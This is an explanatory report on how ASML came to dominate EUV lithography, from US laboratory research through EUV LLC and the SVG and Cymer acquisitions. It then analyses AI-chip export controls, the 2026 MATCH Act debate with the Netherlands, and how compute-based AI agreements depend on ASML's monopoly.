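Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors absorb it too. American researchers solved this in the early 1980s by making mirrors from many very thin layers. Each layer reflects a little of the light, and the reflections add up. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT read about these mirrors and used them to project an image, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. When he presented the result in Japan in 1986, few in the audience believed him.

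Bell Laboratories had a similar reception when it proposed the idea to the US government that year. Reviewers replied that chips would never need lines as fine as a tenth of a micron. Work went ahead anyway at Lawrence Livermore, a federal weapons laboratory, where researchers from the laser-fusion programme proposed a complete system in 1988. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how the effort then grew, with a DARPA lithography programme in 1991, $200 million from Intel in 1992, and a national EUV programme in 1994 that joined Livermore with the Sandia and Berkeley laboratories and Bell.

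The Energy Department stopped paying for the national programme after budget cuts in the mid-1990s. Intel kept the researchers together with its own money, and in 1997 it formed a consortium called EUV LLC with Motorola and AMD. The consortium agreed to pay the three federal laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered all their EUV costs. In return, it received the rights to what they invented, while the government kept free use of the technology for defence.

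### Why ASML got in and Nikon did not

EUV LLC's members made chips, so they needed another company to build the machines. SVG joined at the start. In January 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) reported to Congress that the consortium was also negotiating a licence with Nikon, which had half the world market. Critics warned that Nikon might use taxpayer-funded technology to finish off the American lithography industry. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were paying for the work and should be free to choose the best toolmaker, and that the law already favoured companies that would manufacture in the United States.

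The government refused to let the consortium license Japanese lithography companies but was more willing to consider ASML. Borrus (1998) made the case for ASML in *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* while the decision was still open. American chipmakers would not depend on SVG alone, because it had less than 5 per cent of the market and might not be able to build enough machines. ASML had about 20 per cent, came from an open economy and would weaken Nikon and Canon's hold on the market. Borrus thought the United States would benefit even if only one of SVG and ASML survived, provided ASML promised to build machines there.

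ASML joined the EUV LLC consortium in June 1999 but had not yet committed to EUV. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported that the company was also working on electron-beam lithography with two American partners and on ion-beam lithography in a European programme.

The formal American conditions were strict, though accounts of them differ. According to VerWey, ASML promised to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share the results of its European research. Hacker describes a milder bargain, with an American research centre instead of a factory and a 55 per cent rule that covered only machines sold in the United States, and says nobody ever enforced the rule. ASML now spends about 80 per cent of its purchasing budget in Europe and the Middle East, which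 leaves at most 20 per cent for American suppliers, although these figures cover all its products, not just EUV machines. ASML has large plants in Connecticut and California, but it acquired them with SVG and Cymer, and it assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands.

Keeping Nikon and Canon out did lasting harm to competition in EUV. A former head of EUV LLC, whom VerWey quotes, wrote that the consortium's early failure to foresee the ban "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for the technology. American officials had wanted to avoid dependence on the two Japanese companies, but excluding them made it more likely that the industry would have only one supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

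### The purchase of SVG

ASML announced in October 2000 that it would buy SVG for $1.6 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security, investigated the deal for 45 days without clearing it. In April 2001, ASML announced that the decision had passed to the President (*Presidential review required for approval of the merger*, 2001). Nine days later, the companies reached an agreement with the committee.

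The agreement concerned Tinsley Laboratories, an SVG subsidiary that polished optics, some of them for spy satellites. Semiconductor Digest (2001) reported that ASML had six months to explore alternatives for Tinsley, including a good-faith attempt to sell it, and would have to run it under government restrictions if it found no buyer. VerWey writes that the review forced ASML to divest Tinsley, a stricter condition than the terms announced at the time. Either way, officials negotiated over satellite optics but allowed a foreign company to buy the last American maker of advanced lithography machines. The purchase also brought ASML closer to Intel, one of SVG's main customers.

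### From prototype to product

EUV LLC had expected a machine fit for a chip factory in 2004, but when it closed that year, it had built a full-scale prototype that could print chip patterns. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, but they were too slow and unreliable for production. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009, and Nikon, which had also spent years on electron beams, followed in 2011.

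Zeiss had by then shown that it could make the mirrors. Hacker calculates that they are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have bumps only millimetres high. But even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, so the machine needs an extremely bright source.

Cymer, a company in San Diego, was trying to build an EUV light source. Its design drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. The tin also splashes onto the nearest mirror and dims it. ASML's customers needed about 250 watts of EUV light, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, but for years Cymer could not deliver that much.

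In 2012 ASML was short of money for EUV, even though it dominated the rest of the lithography market. It sold 23 per cent of its shares to Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which also promised €1.38 billion for research over five years. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion. CFIUS and the Justice Department cleared the purchase, which closed in 2013. Engineers from ASML, Cymer and the German laser maker Trumpf eventually reached the target, partly by using smaller beads that made less mess. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, says EUV finally felt like a success in 2018, when chipmakers began spending billions on factories that used the machines. He had once predicted volume production in 2006. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

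### Did the United States give EUV away?

In *How ASML Got EUV*, Potter (2025) asks why a Dutch company ended up selling EUV after American laboratories and companies had spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. One common answer is that the United States gave the technology away without noticing its value.

In 1997 the Commerce Department held a forum on building an all-American consortium and called the next generation of lithography a chance to "regain leadership in international markets". When the Energy Secretary announced EUV LLC that year, reporters first asked whether it would help Japanese toolmakers. The Commerce Department later objected when the German chipmaker Infineon asked to join EUV LLC. But most of the alarm was about Japan, which is one reason ASML was acceptable.

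EUV was both a public and a private invention. Taxpayers paid for much of the early work, but Borrus reports that EUV LLC's members planned to invest about seven times as much as the government in the project. The American consortium spent roughly $270 million in all. By some estimates, the whole industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, so the consortium's share was little more than 1 per cent. Most of the expense came later, when companies had to turn a working prototype into a reliable machine.

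SVG was the only American company with a realistic chance of doing that. It led the market for the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in the mid-1990s, and Intel could have supported SVG as it later supported ASML. But SVG was small and had cash-flow problems by the time ASML bought it. It would have had to survive until 2018 on sales of older machines, and even ASML, with two-thirds of the market, needed help from its customers. Intel and its partners also insisted on having more than one supplier, so they would have wanted a foreign toolmaker in any case.

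It is less clear whether ASML could have succeeded without American research. Its European programme with Zeiss was already making progress on mirror coatings by 2000. Nikon and Canon had no licence from EUV LLC and never finished a production EUV machine, which suggests that access to the research mattered. But they also lacked the income that immersion machines brought ASML, so the two effects are hard to separate.

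The better criticism is that American officials got too little in return. In 1999 they had something ASML wanted, and in 2001 they could block its purchase of SVG, the last major American toolmaker. They obtained promises about American factories and parts but did not hold ASML to them, and they used their power over the SVG sale to protect a subsidiary that made satellite optics.

### What moved abroad

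ASML makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine itself. The main parts come from three countries, according to VerWey and Hofman:

| Part of an EUV machine | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Mirrors | Germany (Zeiss) |
| Laser for the light source | Germany (Trumpf) |
| Generator for the tin droplets | United States (Cymer, owned by ASML) |
| Sensors, mask handlers and mask stages | United States |
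| Vessel for the light source | Netherlands (VDL) |
| System design and final assembly | Netherlands (ASML) |

Chipmakers also need supplies from Japan to use the machine, including the blank plates for masks and much of the photoresist.

The knowledge of how to make these parts work together is mostly Dutch, and it is hard to copy. An ASML engineer once told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese competitor, that his company could not reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. American patents and laboratory results would not have been enough to build them either.

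Lithography is a chokepoint, a necessary input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. The only seller of EUV machines is Dutch, but the Netherlands shares control with Germany and the United States. The Dutch government can block exports of finished machines, and the other two could each block parts that ASML cannot easily replace. Cymer now has a foreign owner, but its engineers still work in San Diego under American law. The American government later relied on such parts and technology when it sought to restrict ASML's sales to China.

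## What the history is used to argue about AI chip controls, 2018 to December 2026

AI chips pack tens of billions of tiny transistors close together, because smaller transistors do more calculations for the same area and electricity. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with EUV machines. If the United States only refused to sell China the finished chips, Chinese companies could try to make their own, so the United States also tries to stop them from getting the machines.

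Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines in production, so they use immersion DUV and expose the same layer several times. One immersion exposure prints lines about 39 nanometres wide. To print finer lines, the chipmaker splits the pattern between exposures, and each exposure must land precisely between the lines of the one before. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each exposure succeeds 99 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only about 67 per cent survive with four.

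The method is expensive, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The method also takes more machine time, so the number of immersion machines in China helps determine how many AI chips the country can make.

### How Washington restricts machines it does not make

The simplest way for the United States to stop sales of foreign lithography machines is to persuade the governments that can block them. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The Dutch government blocked the sale in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

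The other way is extraterritorial control, a US rule that binds foreign companies because their products contain or depend on US technology. Normally, a foreign product bound for China comes under American export law if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. Officials can lower that threshold to zero for particular products. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a product with no American parts if it was made using American technology or software. ASML is exposed to both rules, partly because its subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego.

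The controls on lithography grew in these steps:

| Date | Government | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks the first EUV sale to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools, and bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the more advanced immersion machines |
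| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over some older immersion machines bound for advanced factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts 140 more companies and extends its reach over foreign tools, but exempts Dutch and Japanese exports |

After the ban on Americans helping Chinese factories, ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But under the wider controls, Chinese companies still bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports, and more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. Most of those purchases came after the 2023 rules, so the machines must have been mainly models that the rules still allowed or that governments licensed.

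### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original bill as banning DUV exports to all of China and naming five Chinese chip companies as restricted. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

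The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The replacement text prepared for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require officials to list, within 90 days, "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Immersion DUV would be on the list from the start because it is one of several categories that the definition automatically includes.

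From the day the bill became law, American diplomats would also press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to require licences for sales to China and to refuse them unless there was a strong reason to grant them (a "presumption of denial"). Servicing would need a licence too. If an ally had not adopted these controls after 240 days, or 300 with an extension, the Commerce Department would have to impose them on that country's exports.

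For this purpose, the bill covers foreign machines with any controlled American content, as well as machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern machines contain such chips, so ASML could hardly escape the controls by replacing its American parts. The bill also restricts supplies to any Chinese maker of chip equipment, so it targets China's future lithography companies as well as its chipmakers. It exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. It would expire after five years.

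Servicing matters more than new sales in the short run. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. In the House text, servicing includes software updates, training and remote advice.

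Congressional leaders have attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the first move to do so in July. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits, after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. His was the last approval needed to include them in the package, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill.

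Negotiators softened the servicing provision from an outright ban to a licence requirement, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines. The House text already had a licence requirement in April. One of its reporting clauses implies that officials would judge servicing applications by the same standard as sales, which would mean refusing most of them. The change therefore helps ASML only if the final law sets a more lenient standard or officials are willing to grant licences. The deadline for allies is also unsettled. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives 150 days for the December version, while the House text gives 240.

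The same package includes two bills on the chips themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced AI chips.

### The Dutch and ASML object

The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" in November. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma and prime minister Rob Jetten raised objections in Washington. They say the Netherlands must decide on its own exports, and they prefer to judge licences case by case. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Jetten called the restrictions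 "extremely unwise" when he spoke in Paris beside President Macron.

ASML warned in October that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that the company has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea. ASML stands to lose a lot of revenue, since China supplied a third of its €32.7 billion total in 2025 and should supply about a fifth in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, which would be at least €4.6 billion on 2025 sales. That is more than three times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue usually cited, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of machines.

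Relations were already poor. In June, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described Bloomberg's report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so the company argued that nobody could move and run one without its knowledge. American officials have published no evidence. The need for servicing makes ASML's denial plausible, though its argument is about what is practical and does not account for every machine.

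### Whether an ally has to consent

The Dutch government opposes the bill, arguing that export controls work best when allies cooperate voluntarily. The history partly supports this. Since ASML bought SVG in 2001, Washington has needed a Dutch decision for each of the most important restrictions on ASML, including the 2019 EUV block and the 2023 immersion rules.

Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that waiting for consent has left a large gap. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, says in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that the bill would close it. The group calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". American toolmakers also have a commercial interest in equal rules, because foreign competitors can otherwise make sales that American companies must refuse.

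The United States could probably force ASML to comply. The House text lets officials restrict how foreign companies use essential American components, so the government could let Cymer keep supplying parts for machines going to Taiwan while prohibiting the same parts in machines going to China. ASML also has large plants and customers in the United States that it could not easily give up.

Forcing allies to comply carries risks that getting their consent would avoid. China this year adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both China and the United States. China could also restrict raw materials. And an ally that is punished for using American parts has a reason to develop its own. The author infers this last point from how excluded companies behaved in earlier decades. The House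 text is meant to keep allies from avoiding the controls this way by covering machines with American-designed chips, but it cannot make the Dutch government help with enforcement.

Critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. They argue that it is difficult to ask ASML to give up sales for security while an American company keeps selling China the chips that ASML's machines would make. The AI Overwatch Act would address part of this complaint. Nvidia has also stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to export there, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

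### Whether controls will produce a Chinese Nikon

ASML and the Dutch government say that a ban would accelerate Chinese toolmaking. Neither cites Nikon, and the comparison that follows is this report's own. Japanese chipmakers installed Nikon's poor first stepper beside GCA's and spent years telling Nikon what to fix. A Chinese chipmaker that could buy any ASML machine would have little reason to do the same for a domestic supplier, but one that could not would have reason to help improve even a slow and unreliable Chinese machine.

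Restricted supply also has a precedent. By Hutcheson's account, the leading American supplier's reluctance to ship projection aligners made Japanese chipmakers move to steppers sooner. This is weak evidence about a government ban because it was one company's commercial decision, but the effect was in the direction ASML predicts.

The usual reply is that Nikon could obtain GCA's machine and take it apart, while China cannot buy an EUV machine. This argument is strong for EUV but weak for immersion, because Chinese factories already have hundreds of ASML's DUV machines. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese engineers could dismantle and copy these machines if ASML stopped maintaining them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger because he expects Beijing to use imported machines to build its own industry and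 eventually push ASML out of the market.

Both arguments could be right, because Chinese engineers learn how the machines work while they stay on sale, and a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy copies. The worst arrangement for the United States would be a long warning followed by a ban, since Chinese companies could stock up before the ban and support domestic suppliers afterward. The MATCH Act risks this, and its waiver clause acknowledges the danger of stockpiling.

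China's progress so far does not clearly favour either side. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. That December, a Reuters investigation described an EUV prototype in Shenzhen, built by a team that included former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

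ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and it took another 12 years before chipmakers were building factories around the machines. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing which design works, and some of them helped build it. But most of ASML's delay came from making the light source bright and reliable, and a machine that produces some EUV light is still at the start of that work.

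As late as October 2026, press accounts described Huawei's AI chips as made with imported DUV machines. ASML's expected 2026 sales in China also suggest that Chinese chipmakers depend on imports, because they would not keep spending so much if a domestic immersion machine were good enough. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without foreign tools China probably could not make its own chips "for years to come". Mast was arguing for the bill, but Chinese purchases are consistent with his claim, at least for advanced chips.

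### Whether Chinese money will succeed where Sematech's failed

If Miller's conclusion from GCA applies to China, subsidies alone will not produce a competitive lithography machine there. But China is spending far more than the United States did. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole chip industry, while Sematech spent $75 million on GCA.

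The more important difference is that no American chipmaker had to buy GCA's stepper. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half the equipment in new capacity, with exceptions where suitable Chinese machines did not exist. Export controls add to the pressure to buy Chinese tools, since some chipmakers cannot get a foreign machine at all.

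Captive customers can give a toolmaker revenue, years of factory trials and a reason to keep going, but its machines may still be poor, and a chipmaker forced to use worse tools becomes less competitive. Beijing may accept that disadvantage for AI chips, which matter for more than profit, but a company selling ordinary chips abroad will find it harder to accept.

Nikon's failure with EUV is a further reason for caution. China can use subsidies in place of the income from immersion machines that Nikon lacked. It will probably take longer to replace Zeiss's mirrors, Trumpf's lasers and the experience of fitting them together, so the history suggests that China will have an immersion machine well before a competitive EUV one. This is the author's forecast, and it could prove wrong if China recruits more of ASML's former engineers.

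### Miller on chokepoints, and the Soviet comparison

In *Rewire*, Miller advises the United States to fund research around the chokepoints it still holds. This fits the lithography history, because Washington had more influence over ASML when ASML wanted American research. The advice does not settle how often to use a chokepoint, and each new restriction gives foreign customers and allied suppliers another reason to look for a substitute.

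A reviewer of Chris Miller's *Chip War* has objected that Miller doubts export controls did much to hold back the Soviet Union, yet trusts them to hold back China. Soviet agents obtained Western chips and tools despite the controls, and Miller blames much of the Soviet Union's backwardness on its policy of copying, which kept Soviet chips years behind the originals.

The two positions are compatible if China's bottleneck is harder to get around than the Soviet Union's was. In the 1970s and 1980s, several companies made lithography machines that a buyer could ship through a third country. Today only ASML sells EUV machines, which are huge and need its help to keep working. The objection is stronger for immersion machines, because China already has them. Unlike the Soviet Union, China also has a large commercial electronics industry that can buy and test domestic tools.

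### AI agreements that depend on the monopoly

Some proposals for governing AI also depend on controlling chip production. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny access to them, and because only a few companies can supply them. ASML's monopoly on EUV is among the strongest examples of this concentrated supply. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, drafted an international agreement to limit AI training. Monitoring AI chips would be a central way to check compliance.

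Such an agreement becomes harder to verify if a country can build AI chips in factories that inspectors do not know about. While ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, inspectors can start with its short list of customers and trace the chips from their factories. If a Chinese company also supplied the machines, inspectors would need Beijing to open that company's customer list too. If China makes working chips with its own EUV machines between 2028 and 2030, an agreement that relied only on ASML's records could be out of date within a few years of being signed.

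Huawei's AI chips can be made with immersion lithography, without EUV, which already weakens the assumption. An agreement would have to count the DUV machines in China too, including stockpiled ones. It would also need Beijing's cooperation, which may be harder to get while Washington is using the same supply chain to hold China back. The author infers this tension from the chokepoint's two uses, as a weapon against China and as a means of verifying an agreement with it.
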